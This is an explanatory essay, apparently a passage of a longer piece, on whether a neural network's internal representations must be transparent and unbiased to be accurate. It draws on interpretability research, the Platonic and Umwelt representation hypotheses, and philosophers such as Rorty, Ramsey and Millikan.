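# Must a model's internal representations be transparent and unbiased to be accurate?

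## What do "accurate", "transparent" and "unbiased" mean for a state inside a model?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers from the list before it. Researchers call the intermediate lists the network's internal representations because parts of them seem to stand for things outside the network, such as the edge of an object or the mood of a film review. In the strict sense, a representation is an internal state that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside these networks.

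People disagree about what makes a representation good. On the mirror view, a good representation is a passive copy of the world, free of any viewpoint. On the causal-role view, a state represents partly through what it does in the system, and it can drive behaviour and still be accurate. Some of this disagreement is real, and some arises because "accurate", "transparent" and "unbiased" each have several meanings.

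### Inside a trained network

Training sets the weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what each layer computes. *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) describes training as a search. The designer supplies examples, each an input xᵢ with a desired output yᵢ, and chooses a family of possible functions. The training program then looks for the function f in that family with the smallest loss, commonly the sum of the squared errors, Σ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². This loss measures only outputs. Nobody specifies the activations, the numbers computed by the layers between input and output, so they take whatever form results from the search.

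For a layer of d neurons, the activations on one input are a point in a d-dimensional space, and a property of the input may correspond to a direction in that space. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the direction for "positive review" is (0.6, 0.8). A review that produces the activations (1, 2) then has the feature at strength 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, and a review that produces (2, −1) has it at strength 0.4. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) sets out a common assumption that the whole list of activations is a sum of such vectors, one for each concept present. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

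A probe is a small model that predicts a property from a network's activations. To build one for sentiment, a researcher runs a few thousand labelled reviews through the network, records the activations h at some layer, and fits a simple formula, usually of the form Wh + b, to predict the labels. If the probe does well on new reviews, the activations contain information about sentiment. But later layers may not use that information, as Barez and colleagues stress, because activations can include leftovers from earlier processing.

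An intervention tests whether a network uses an internal state. The researcher changes the state and observes what changes downstream. In activation patching, the researcher runs the network normally, runs it again with some activations replaced by those from another input, and measures the difference in a chosen score, such as how strongly the network favors the right answer. The best-known intervention is probably on a vector component for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Templeton and colleagues found in 2024. When they amplified it, the network's output kept returning to the bridge.

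### Vehicle, content and a faulty thermometer

The Golden Gate case also shows that the word "feature" is ambiguous. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use it sometimes for a component of the model and sometimes for a property of the input. Even the first use varies, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions and nodes of circuits among the things called features. Philosophers usually avoid the main confusion by distinguishing a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the physical or numerical state that does the representing, here a pattern of activations. The content is the condition in the world that the state represents. A property of the vehicle, such as its size or how tangled it looks, need not be a property of the content,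 just as the activations that represent the bridge are not orange.

Only some contents can be accurate. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mental Representation* distinguishes indicative content, which informs its recipient, from imperative content, which works more like a command. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation*, an experience of a ripe strawberry as red is accurate, while a desire to eat the moon is inappropriate. A state that merely triggers an action may work well or badly, but showing that it is true or false takes further argument.

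A thermometer that always reads 2 degrees high is biased. The vehicle is the height of the liquid in the tube, and the content is a temperature. A person who takes the printed scale at face value will believe that an 18-degree room is at 20 degrees. A heating controller connected to the same thermometer could subtract 2 from every reading. The scale would still be biased, but the thermometer would track temperature perfectly for the controller, which is its consumer (the part of a system that uses a representation to produce further states or behaviour).

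One might object that this only moves the accuracy from the thermometer to the pair of thermometer and controller. That seems right, but activations in a neural network have no built-in scale, so we can only judge their accuracy together with the later layers that use them. We can't say whether a strength of 2.2 along some direction is too high or too low until we know what those layers do with it. Similarly, a thermometer reading of 68 in a room at 20 degrees Celsius is correct if the scale is Fahrenheit.

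This does not excuse every error. The controller itself has to subtract the 2 degrees; it isn't enough that an engineer could have done so. The correction also has to fit the conditions. If the offset grows to 5 degrees in a frost, a controller that still subtracts 2 is wrong by 3 degrees on the nights when the heating matters. And some errors can't be corrected this way. Suppose a second thermometer reads 3 degrees too high half the time and 3 too low the other half, at random. It has no bias, because its errors average to zero, but every reading is wrong. A consumer could average many readings, but no fixed correction would make each one accurate.

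### Transparent, neutral, biased

A "transparent" representation in a model can be direct, readable, or both. It is direct if the system adds nothing of its own to what is represented, and readable if a human who inspects it can understand it. A layer that passes on a million pixel values unchanged is direct, but hardly anyone could tell from the numbers what is in the picture. The "feels like" temperature in a weather forecast is easy to read but not direct, because it combines the air temperature with the wind and facts about how human skin loses heat.

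A neutral representation is independent of the system's viewpoint, goals and actions. A direct representation isn't necessarily neutral, since a photograph may add nothing to the scene and still show it from one particular spot. A representation that depends on a viewpoint can still be accurate. If a robot's internal state represents a chair leg as 30 centimetres ahead, its accuracy depends on where the leg actually is relative to the robot.

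"Bias" is the most ambiguous of the three words. In ordinary speech it covers any departure from neutrality, as *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) observes, but its technical uses can be much more specific. Four narrower senses come up in arguments about representations, and only one of them, social bias, implies criticism.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent (direct) | Adds nothing of the system's own | A layer that passes pixel values on unchanged |
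| Transparent (readable) | Open to a human who inspects it | A neuron that is active for "blue" and for nothing else |
| Neutral | Independent of the system's viewpoint, goals and actions | A floor plan, as against "chair leg 30 cm ahead" |
| Statistical bias | Gap between an estimator's average value and the true value | The thermometer that reads 2 degrees high |
| Inductive bias | A learner's preference among hypotheses that fit the data equally well | A program that picks the simplest rule that fits |
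| Representation bias | Tendency to encode some features more strongly than others that the network computes equally well | An easy feature that dominates a layer's activity |
| Social bias | Associations about groups of people that are unfair, or harmful when someone acts on them | A vector for "nurse" that lies nearer "female" than "male" |

Statistical bias is a property of a procedure over many uses. *How to Shift Bias* writes it as E(g) − t, the expected guess minus the target, so a single guess can be wrong but cannot be biased in this sense.

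Inductive bias is a property of the learner, and every learner needs it. Hellström and colleagues note that infinitely many functions fit any finite set of data perfectly and that most of them just memorise the examples, so something other than the data has to favour one over the rest. As an example of a bad preference, *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) describes a program that considers only straight lines and so will never capture y = x², however much data it gets. But according to *How to Shift Bias*, a strong inductive bias reduces statistical bias if it happens to be correct and increases it if it is wrong. Someone who asks for an "unbiased" model without specifying the kind of bias could therefore be asking for two incompatible things.

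Representation bias concerns the vehicle. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to output two features of its input, an easy one and a hard one, and got both right on inputs it wasn't trained on. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in activity and the hard one for about 5%. This imbalance doesn't make the network wrong about either feature, but it can mislead researchers who take the amount of activity as a measure of importance.

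Unlike the other kinds of bias, social bias involves a moral standard. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023) defines it as disproportionate weight for or against a thing, person or group, usually in a way that people consider unfair. The "nurse" vector in the table comes from word representations trained on news articles, a case that Hellström and colleagues review. They also discuss what other authors call historical bias, where a model produces outcomes that nobody wants even though its data record the world without measurement or sampling errors. So a representation could be objectionable precisely because it matches the statistics of its source quite well. Its accuracy depends on whether it represents how often newspapers put two words together or what nurses are like.

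### Four standards of accuracy

The most familiar standard for accuracy is correct content. A state that represents a strawberry as red is accurate if the strawberry is red. This standard applies case by case, and to use it we need to know what the state represents, which is often the hardest part for an activation vector.

Structural correspondence is a match between relations among internal states and relations among the things represented. The match always holds for some relations and not for others. A metro map, for example, gets the order of the stations and the interchanges right but the distances wrong. The faulty thermometer has good structural correspondence even without its helpful controller. It reads 12 and 22 in rooms at 10 and 20 degrees, so the order and the difference of 10 are right and only the zero point is wrong. Williams and colleagues mention a family of philosophical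 theories on which such correspondences determine what a representation represents, as well as making it accurate.

Many networks work with probabilities, and the natural standard of accuracy for these is calibration. One dry day doesn't refute a forecast of a 70% chance of rain, but one can check a long run of forecasts. They are calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% forecast, about 20% of the days given a 20% forecast, and so on. Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about any particular day beyond the town's average.

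The last standard is sufficiency for a task. A thermostat that switches the heating on below 20 degrees needs only one bit of information, which is whether the room is below 20. A state that carries only this bit has discarded almost everything about the temperature, but it is sufficient for the thermostat. The same state would not be enough for keeping a weather record.

To cover all of these cases, we can call a representation accurate when its content, as the system itself uses it, matches how things are, to a stated degree and for stated purposes. Without a stated degree and purpose, we can't say whether the metro map is accurate.

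### What counts as a world model

Disputes about accuracy in AI are often about whether a network has a "world model", a term that also lacks an agreed meaning. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) offers a definition that experiments can test. It uses the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose world is a living room. A camera turns the room into an image (step α), and the first part of the network turns the image into activations (f₁). The rest of the network turns the activations into motor commands.

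There are two ways to get from the room to a simple floor plan with the robot's position on it. One can look at the room and draw the plan, which is a function φ from the world to the model. Or one can follow the camera and the first part of the network and then apply some simple read-out g to the activations. The network contains a world model if both routes lead to the same place:

φ(room) = g(f₁(α(room)))

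The function g must be simple because, if it could be any function, it might construct the floor plan on its own, and its success would reveal little about the network. Usually g is linear, which makes it a linear probe of the kind described above.

Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is learned if no equally simple function could read it straight off the input. This excludes, for example, a rough linear model of which capital belongs to which country, because counts of which words occur together already contain one. A world model is emergent if no equally simple function could recover it from the output, since otherwise the task itself would have forced the network to have it. It is causal if its state determines some aspect of what the network does. Their example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in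 Amazon reviews. One neuron in it tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When the researchers held that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive text. The neuron did not determine which character came next, so this world model is causal but incomplete; a complete one would determine the entire output. For general-purpose systems, Li and colleagues expect only local world models, which operate on some inputs and not on others.

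Good behaviour is not enough to meet the definition. A program could play tic-tac-toe flawlessly from a table of move sequences, but Li and colleagues see no use in saying that it has a model of the game. The equation need only hold approximately, and a network may combine a world model with rough rules of thumb, as one trained on the board game Othello seems to do.

The definition leaves out what many people most want from a world model, a representation of how the world changes when something acts on it, which the paper leaves for later work. In the fuller sense, a world model is internal structure that encodes the states of an environment and how they change, and that the system uses. The paper's criteria test whether the system encodes the states and whether it uses that encoding.

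The definition does not require directness, since the floor plan is a simplification by design and may omit the colour of the carpet. Where the world has no exact mathematical description, though, Li and colleagues suggest restricting φ to functions that a person can understand, which would add a readability requirement. This restriction is sensible for an experimenter, who has to look for something in particular. But Barez and colleagues define a concept so that it need not have any natural human description, and a network could organise its activations around such concepts. A search limited to human categories would then miss an accurate structure, and the failure would be due as much to the searcher's vocabulary as to the network.

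### Several questions in one

"Must accurate representations be transparent and unbiased?" therefore breaks up into at least these questions:

- Must an accurate representation be direct, or may the system compress, select and add?
- Must it be neutral, or can it depend on where the system is and what it is trying to do?
- Must a human be able to read it, and if not, how could anyone check that it is accurate?
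- Must it be free of statistical bias, even where the consumer corrects for the bias?
- Given that every learner has an inductive bias, which ones lead towards accurate representations and which lead away from them?
- Must a network encode everything it computes with equal strength?
- Can a representation be accurate and socially biased at once?

The questions may have different answers, and the answer to any one of them can depend on the standard of accuracy. A constant offset of 2 degrees makes the content incorrect for anyone who trusts the printed scale, but it preserves the structural correspondence. A defender of the mirror view would answer yes to the first two questions and probably to the fourth. A yes to the third does not follow from a yes to any of the others, because even a perfect copy of something complicated may be too complicated to read.

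## Why think that a good representation is a mirror of the world?

The mirror view starts from the observation that mistakes in a picture come from the camera or the photographer, not from the thing pictured. If a photograph shows a dark line across a clean white wall, the line probably came from a scratch on the lens. Removing scratches, colour casts and selective cropping removes the mistakes too. Applied to minds and machines, this suggests that the less an observer contributes to a representation, the less can go wrong with it.

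Two other considerations support the view. First, a copy made for no particular purpose should serve any purpose, including ones nobody has thought of yet, while a picture shaped by one goal may fail when the goal changes. Second, clean mirrors facing the same scene show the same image, while distorting mirrors can differ in endless ways. So if independent observers end up with the same picture, one might conclude that they have all stopped adding things of their own.

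The argument from error is incomplete because, even if all error comes from the observer, some of what the observer adds may not be error. The heating controller, for example, removes a mistake by adding a correction to the faulty thermometer's reading. The argument from agreement is harder to dismiss, and the recent debate in machine learning is mostly about it.

### Rorty's history of the mirror

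The best-known critic of this picture is the American philosopher Richard Rorty. In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), he argued that philosophers came to treat knowledge as accurate representation because of a metaphor, not a discovery. In his account, Descartes turned the mind into an inner space where ideas pass before an inner eye, so it became natural to ask whether they match anything outside. Locke compared the effect of the senses on the mind to marks pressed into wax. Kant held that the mind gives experience its form, and many philosophers after him saw it as their job to examine the mind and tell everyone else what it could represent. Rorty also quotes Francis Bacon, who complained in 1605 that the mind is less like a clear glass than an enchanted one, full of superstition until someone corrects it.

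Rorty's objection concerns justification. Borrowing from Wilfrid Sellars, he argued that Locke had confused the cause of a belief with a reason for it. Light from a strawberry can cause someone to believe that the strawberry is red, but to defend that belief they have to offer other claims, such as that the lighting was normal. Rorty also drew on W. V. O. Quine's point that we test our claims against the evidence together, not one by one. So no set of inner pictures can be the foundation for all our other beliefs, and nobody can set all their beliefs aside and compare them directly with the world. For Rorty, calling a belief an accurate representation was an "automatic and empty compliment" to beliefs that help us do what we want. He accepted that there is a world and that it causes our beliefs, but denied that matching the world explains why some of them are justified.

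A researcher who studies a neural network is better placed than Rorty's philosopher to check whether a representation is accurate. In Li and colleagues' example of the robot vacuum cleaner, the researcher can see both the living room and the activations. The check can fail, so "accurate" is not an empty compliment there. But the researcher is comparing the network with their own floor plan, and Rorty would presumably ask what makes that plan accurate. This question hardly matters for a living room, but it matters more where experts disagree about the right description.

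### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Machine learning researchers have revived the argument from agreement, this time with measurements. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they differ in architecture, training objective and type of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things on a wall. On this hypothesis, photographs and captions are the shadows, and networks recover more of the world behind them as they grow. Huh and colleagues connect this with convergent realism, the philosophical view that science is converging on the truth.

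Two networks may have different numbers of neurons, so Huh and colleagues compare their similarity structures instead of their individual neurons. A network f gives any two inputs xᵢ and xⱼ a similarity K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩, the inner product of their activation vectors. To compare a vision model with a language model, they used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the 10 other images most similar to it in the vision model and the 10 other captions most similar to its caption in the language model. They then counted how many of those captions belonged to those 10 images. If 3 of the 10 match, the image scores 0.3. The alignment of the two models is the average score over all images. Unrelated models would score about 0.01.

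Among 78 vision models, those that solved more of a standard set of tasks had more similar representations. Language models that predicted text better also aligned better with vision models. But the alignment scores between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

Other researchers have found agreement between vision and language models by different methods. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) review an experiment by Schnaus and colleagues, who matched images to words without any paired examples, using only the internal geometry of a vision model and a language model. On a benchmark with ten categories, 51.1% of their matches were correct, where guessing would give 10%. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that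 the structure shared by the two kinds of model also reflects fine distinctions in human judgments.

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect networks to converge. First, the more tasks a network must handle, the fewer representations work for all of them. Second, larger models can express more functions, so they are more likely to get close to the best one, if one exists. Third, deep networks favour simple solutions, which keeps large models from settling on needlessly complicated ones.

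They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world made of separate events. The learner in it has to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. Up to a constant, the best similarity measure for this job is the pointwise mutual information of the two observations:

K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Suppose boats appear in 10% of time windows, gulls in 10%, and both together in 4%. If they were independent, they would appear together in only 1%. The actual rate is 4 times that, so their similarity is log 4, or about 1.4. Now suppose every event has exactly one picture and one description. Then the pictures of boats and gulls occur together as often as the descriptions do, so a learner that sees only pictures arrives at the same similarity as one that reads only text.

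The proof depends on this one-to-one match, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge, but real pictures and sentences leave out different things. Their example is the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which no image conveys. They suggest that when two sources contain different information, the information they share limits how far alignment can rise.

The hypothesis is further from the mirror view than its name suggests. It concerns relations among inputs, so it requires structural correspondence rather than a direct copy. One of the three reasons for convergence is an inductive bias of the networks themselves. Even one of Huh and colleagues' own examples may not be neutral. They arranged colours by how often they occur together in images, and again by how language models represent their names. The two layouts were roughly the same, and both resembled a standard map of how colours look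 to people. That map describes human colour vision, and an animal with different receptors would need a different one.

Models can also agree without being accurate, just as two thermometers agree if both read 2 degrees too high. Ramidi and Scharp accept that models trained on different kinds of data share structure, but they call the Platonic conclusion unjustified. All the data come from human activity on Earth, so the shared structure might reflect human conditions rather than anything more fundamental.

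### How much do the models really agree?

Several groups repeated the measurements in 2026. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that large models can score higher merely because they are large. One cause is width. Centred kernel alignment, a popular measure that compares the whole table of similarities at once, gives two unrelated sets of activations a score that grows roughly with d/n, the number of dimensions divided by the number of samples. The other cause is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so two 12-layer models offer 144 chances of a lucky match and two 48-layer models offer 2,304.

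To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, recomputed the score, including the search for the best layers, and repeated this many times. The score that shuffled data exceed only 5% of the time, τ, then becomes the new zero:

calibrated score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ

If τ is 0.25, a raw score of 0.30 becomes a calibrated score of only about 0.07. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction reduced the correlation between centred kernel alignment and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. As models become more capable, they seem to become more alike in which items they represent as neighbours, but not in how far apart they represent them. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation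 Hypothesis and see it as a refinement of the Platonic one, since models that matched in full would also have the same neighbours.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) question whether even agreement about neighbours means much. In a collection of 1,024 items, the 10 nearest neighbours are the nearest 1%. If the collection contains few vehicles, a bus may be the nearest item to a car in both a vision model and a language model because nothing closer is available. With more items, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make of car for the language model. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the agreement score between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This is still far above chance, but pairs of models from the same modality kept scores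 between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. The cross-modal score held steady when the neighbourhood grew with the collection so that it always covered the nearest 1%. So the two kinds of model share broad categories but differ in how they arrange items within them.

A defender of the Platonic hypothesis could answer that captions leave the detail out. Koepke and colleagues tested this with photographs and captions of up to 500 words, all written by Gemini. Longer captions increased the agreement between vision and language models, but the gain levelled off between 100 and 250 words. On a measure that compares the full ordering of similarities, vision and language models then reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models, whereas language models agreed closely with each other about the order of items within a category. Koepke and colleagues conclude that both modalities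 encode fine detail but arrange it differently. Any visual detail that Gemini tends to overlook would be missing at every length, though, so the results seem to weaken the defender's answer without ruling it out.

The trend is also in dispute. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, recent models no longer follow the trend that Huh and colleagues reported, although two of the original measures still partly show it. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) attributes some of this departure to poor captions. With detailed human-written captions, the correlation between scores on a general knowledge test and alignment with a vision model was 0.66, compared with 0.46 with the noisy Wikipedia captions. It was still 0.59 after a language model shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. Mathematical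 ability showed no significant correlation with alignment. Cross-modal scores with the better captions passed 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same modality. But these experiments again used 1,024 items and 10 neighbours, so they support the trend in coarse structure and don't address the objection about fine structure.

Scale may not be what drives the agreement, either. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports that a text encoder with 109 million parameters aligned with vision better than language models 660 times its size, and that next-word prediction is an inefficient way to get alignment. If that result holds up, the training objective can matter more than size, which the original hypothesis does not predict.

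The most interesting new evidence for convergence concerns how internal states affect what a model says. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) assigns each word a vector, the change to a model's internal state that most increases its tendency to produce that word. The vectors of vision and language models approximately match after a single rotation. To test this match, the experimenters took a word's vector from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to the part of a vision-language model's internal state that corresponds to one region of an image. The model then named a different object in that region and nowhere else. A shared statistical artefact would be unlikely to transfer so neatly. But this is convergence in the causal role of representations, and a representation that was only a passive mirror would have no such role.

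Whether two models share a representation depends on the test. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) orders the tests of agreement from strong to weak and proposes describing what two models share by the set of tests they pass. Vision and language models pass tests of coarse neighbourhood, but so far they mostly fail tests of distance and of fine neighbourhood.

### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

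*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation for the agreement. "Umwelt" is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the part of the world that matters to a particular organism. A bee's Umwelt includes ultraviolet patterns on flowers but excludes red. On this hypothesis, a system's representations depend on its constraints, so systems represent things alike where their constraints overlap. An organism's constraints include its senses, body, goals and energy supply, and a network's include its architecture, data and training objective.

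Today's networks have much in common. People took the photographs used to train them, usually of places where people live, and chose the categories they learn. Engineers also based parts of the architectures on ideas about human vision. Bosch and colleagues therefore think the studies of alignment have found one cluster of human-like systems rather than a universal endpoint.

They also reject the assumption that more detail is always better. A human would need a brain about ten times larger to process everything in view as sharply as the centre of the visual field. An animal that has to dodge a blurred shape rushing towards it may do worse if it waits for a sharper image. Such an animal discards information because it has adapted to its circumstances, and a better copy of the scene would not help it.

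The two hypotheses make different predictions:

| Question | Platonic hypothesis | Umwelt hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to capable systems with very different data and goals? | They become more alike | They form separate clusters |
| What explains the remaining differences? | Noise, limited capacity or missing information | Different constraints, so many differences are useful |
| What does more scale do? | It shrinks the differences | It leaves differences wherever the constraints differ |
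| How many best representations are there? | One | Possibly many |

Bosch and colleagues cite as evidence differences that look systematic. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of photoreceptor where humans have three, and the Bogong moth has visual neurons that work as a star compass. More closely related species have more similar patterns of brain connectivity. Differences also arise within a species, since people can develop new specialised brain regions by learning to read or playing Pokémon for years. Standard image classifiers rely more on texture and less on overall shape than people do.

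Not all of this counts against the Platonic hypothesis. Huh and colleagues grant that different sensors deliver different information and that this limits convergence. They also restrict their claim to systems that perform well on many tasks, which excludes the moth. Bosch and colleagues also list differences between networks that started from different random weights, but a random starting point is not much like an ecological niche, and a Platonist would call those differences noise. Stronger evidence against the hypothesis would come from two systems that have much the same information and still organise it differently. Koepke and colleagues, who also use the word Umwelt for what they found, come close to this with their results on long captions.

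To decide between the hypotheses, Bosch and colleagues want researchers to study networks with data from smell or echolocation, less familiar architectures, and goals other than naming objects. If current networks align with humans and not with other animals, that would point to a human cluster. A sharper test might be to train several large networks on the same rich data with different goals, then keep enlarging them. The Platonic hypothesis would gain a lot of support if their fine structure became more similar, but stable differences that followed the goals would count against it.

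The experiment would also make both sides address the same question. Huh and colleagues make a claim about the limit of scale, whereas Bosch and colleagues doubt that speculating about that limit helps explain the animals we observe. They do suggest that a bee with more brain capacity and more data would still not see the world as a human does.

### Where do the constraints come from?

A realist can accept most of this and still ask why the constraints overlap where they do. Bosch and colleagues note that photoreceptor systems evolved several times independently, and that echolocation, sight, touch and whiskers can all detect solid objects that block the way. They explain such cases as overlaps between Umwelten, with no need for a single best representation. But bats and mice presumably overlap on solid objects because solid objects stop them both, and would do so whatever either animal represented.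 Bosch and colleagues themselves say that vision and language models agree because both have to represent the same coarse causal structure to perform well, and that structure is part of the world.

This seems to me a good reply, but it supports less than the full Platonic hypothesis. It gives a reason to think that much of what different systems share corresponds to something real. It doesn't show that only one representation is best, or that whatever the systems don't share is a mistake. For example, the ultraviolet patterns on flowers that guide bees are real, even though humans don't see them.

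Some overlaps also come from very local parts of the world. If most photographers hold their cameras at eye level, models trained on their pictures may agree about what things look like from eye level. There is a real fact behind the agreement, but it is a fact about photographers as much as about things. Agreement among systems with similar constraints is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among systems with very different ones. (Whether selection for usefulness tends to produce accurate perception at all is a further dispute.)

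### Discovered or constructed?

Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, uses ideas from the philosophy of science to distinguish two views of the structures that networks learn. Realism holds that the structures exist in nature and the network finds them. The opposite view, which Culcu calls structural idealism, holds that they are constructs for organising experience and making predictions. Culcu used a decision tree to classify what machine learning papers assume about this, asking, for instance, whether a paper treats the structure as found in the data or as imposed by the architecture and training. Culcu classified three of five papers as structural idealism and none as realism. This is weak evidence about the field, because one person did all the coding and the five papers were mostly about how to explain or interpret models. The sample did not include Huh and colleagues'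 paper, which would surely have been classified as realist.

Culcu suggests that if networks discover real patterns, different architectures should converge. This is reasonable, but convergence would not show that the patterns are real, because learners with the same biases could also converge on the same construct. A representation can also be constructed and still capture a real pattern, as a metro map does when it shows the stations in their actual order.

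Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, separates two senses of representation. In the functional sense, an activation pattern represents because of what it does in the network. In the relational sense, a model represents a target to the degree that its features correspond to features of the target. In a simple regression that predicts weight from height, nearly every part corresponds to something in the world. Duede contrasts this with lattice gas automata, which simulate fluids on a flat grid in discrete time steps. Real fluids have no such grid, but physicists have used these simulations to model large-scale patterns of flow. Duede thinks we are at most justified in treating deep learning models as highly idealised models of this sort. Their inputs and outputs correspond to measurable things, but we have no good general reason to believe that the individual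 units and weights in between do.

He considers several reasons for believing in a finer match and rejects them. The fact that each layer transforms the output of the one before does not show that the layers build concepts from simpler concepts. Maps that highlight the important parts of an image are consistent with too many explanations. A network that labels eagles correctly may rely on the blurred backgrounds common in wildlife photography. When a network spreads its information over all its units, changing one weight or retraining the network changes what every unit contributes, so the meaning of any single unit seems accidental.

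The argument about retraining is evidence against the view that single units mirror the world, but not against Huh and colleagues' view that the relations between representations do. Ramidi and Scharp point out that if someone trains the same kind of model twice on the same data, the vector for "cat" will point in a different direction each time, but a simple transformation will take one whole set of vectors to the other, so the relations between the vectors stay the same.

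Duede also wrote before experiments such as the one on the Golden Gate Bridge component, which give some reason to assign content to particular directions in a network. He could reply that these experiments show how a component affects the output, which is representation in the functional sense, but not whether the component corresponds to anything in the world.

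## Can a structure that drives behaviour also be right about the world?

Defenders of the causal-role view think Duede's two senses of representation, functional and relational, are connected, because some structures can drive behaviour successfully only if they match something in the world. They begin by objecting that people use the word "representation" too freely.

### Ramsey's job description

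The philosopher William Ramsey made this complaint in his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*. He proposed a test called the job description challenge, which Gładziejewski explains in *Action Guidance is not Enough, Representations need Correspondence too*. An internal state that scientists call a representation passes only if what it does in the mechanism amounts to standing in for something. If one could replace "represents" with "causes" throughout the explanation and lose nothing, the state fails.

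Ramsey's main target was the receptor, a state that responds reliably to some condition, such as a neuron in an animal's visual cortex that becomes active whenever a certain stimulus appears. Responding reliably isn't enough to make a state a representation, because many things in nature vary together without representing each other. Nor is it enough for the response to be useful to a larger system. A gun's firing pin is useful because it moves reliably when someone pulls the trigger, but it doesn't represent the trigger. Ramsey thought it didn't help to require that the state be useful because of the information it carries. He argued that only an intelligent interpreter could use that information as something beyond the reliable response, and that brains contain no such interpreter.

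The complaint applies to machine learning too. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, cites Ramsey's later remark that researchers call nearly every causal step between a network's input and its output a representation. On that usage, every activation in every layer qualifies, so the claim that a network has representations is almost uninformative. Yetman proposes stricter conditions, under which a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in producing that behaviour. A street map of Toronto also carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but a pedestrian doesn't use that information, so the map doesn't represent ink for them. These conditions exclude a lot, but they may not exclude the firing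 pin, since a gun's reliable firing in all sorts of weather may count as robust behaviour.

### States that describe and direct at once

On the mirror view, an internal state should first record how things are, and another part of the system should then decide what to do. In *Embodiment and the Philosophy of Mind*, Clark (1998) finds this view in David Marr's influential theory of vision, on which the visual system builds a detailed three-dimensional model of the scene for the rest of the mind to use. Clark contrasts it with research on "animate vision", which studies how a system can see well enough to act with as little computation as possible. Someone whose coffee cup is bright yellow can find it by searching for a yellow patch, without modelling the rest of the kitchen. They can then grasp it by following a rule like "reach for whatever I'm looking at", so the direction of their gaze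 replaces a stored location.

Clark also describes a robot that stores its knowledge of a place as a routine for getting there from where it is. This map controls the robot's movement directly, without a separate planner. He calls such representations action-oriented and contrasts them with action-neutral ones, which don't specify what to do. Action-neutral representations are more flexible, but the system needs further computation to turn them into movement. Clark suspects that they are rare in animals and go together with having a public language.

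An action-oriented state can be wrong even though it isn't neutral. If someone replaces the cup with a yellow bowl, the search ends at the bowl. Similarly, the robot's routine takes it to an empty spot if someone moves its destination.

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, gives a more precise account of how a state can do both jobs. In an example she borrows from Elizabeth Anscombe, the same list of groceries can serve as a shopping list or as an inventory. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag when the list is a shopping list, and in the list when it is an inventory. The shopping list has imperative content, which Millikan calls directive, and the inventory has indicative content, which she calls descriptive. She thinks that many simple representations have both. A hen's food call, for example, has the descriptive content "there is food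 here now" and the directive content "come here and eat". The call directly prompts the chicks to go where the hen has found food, presumably without their first forming a belief about food, combining it with a desire to eat, and drawing a conclusion.

A hen's food call is false if there is no food nearby, even if the chicks obey it promptly. Millikan derives this truth condition from what such calls have done for hens and chicks in the past. She treats perception similarly. The layout an animal sees is also a layout of things to climb, grasp or pass through. Whether a gap is passable depends on the animal's body, but it is still a matter of fact, like a robot's distance from a chair leg.

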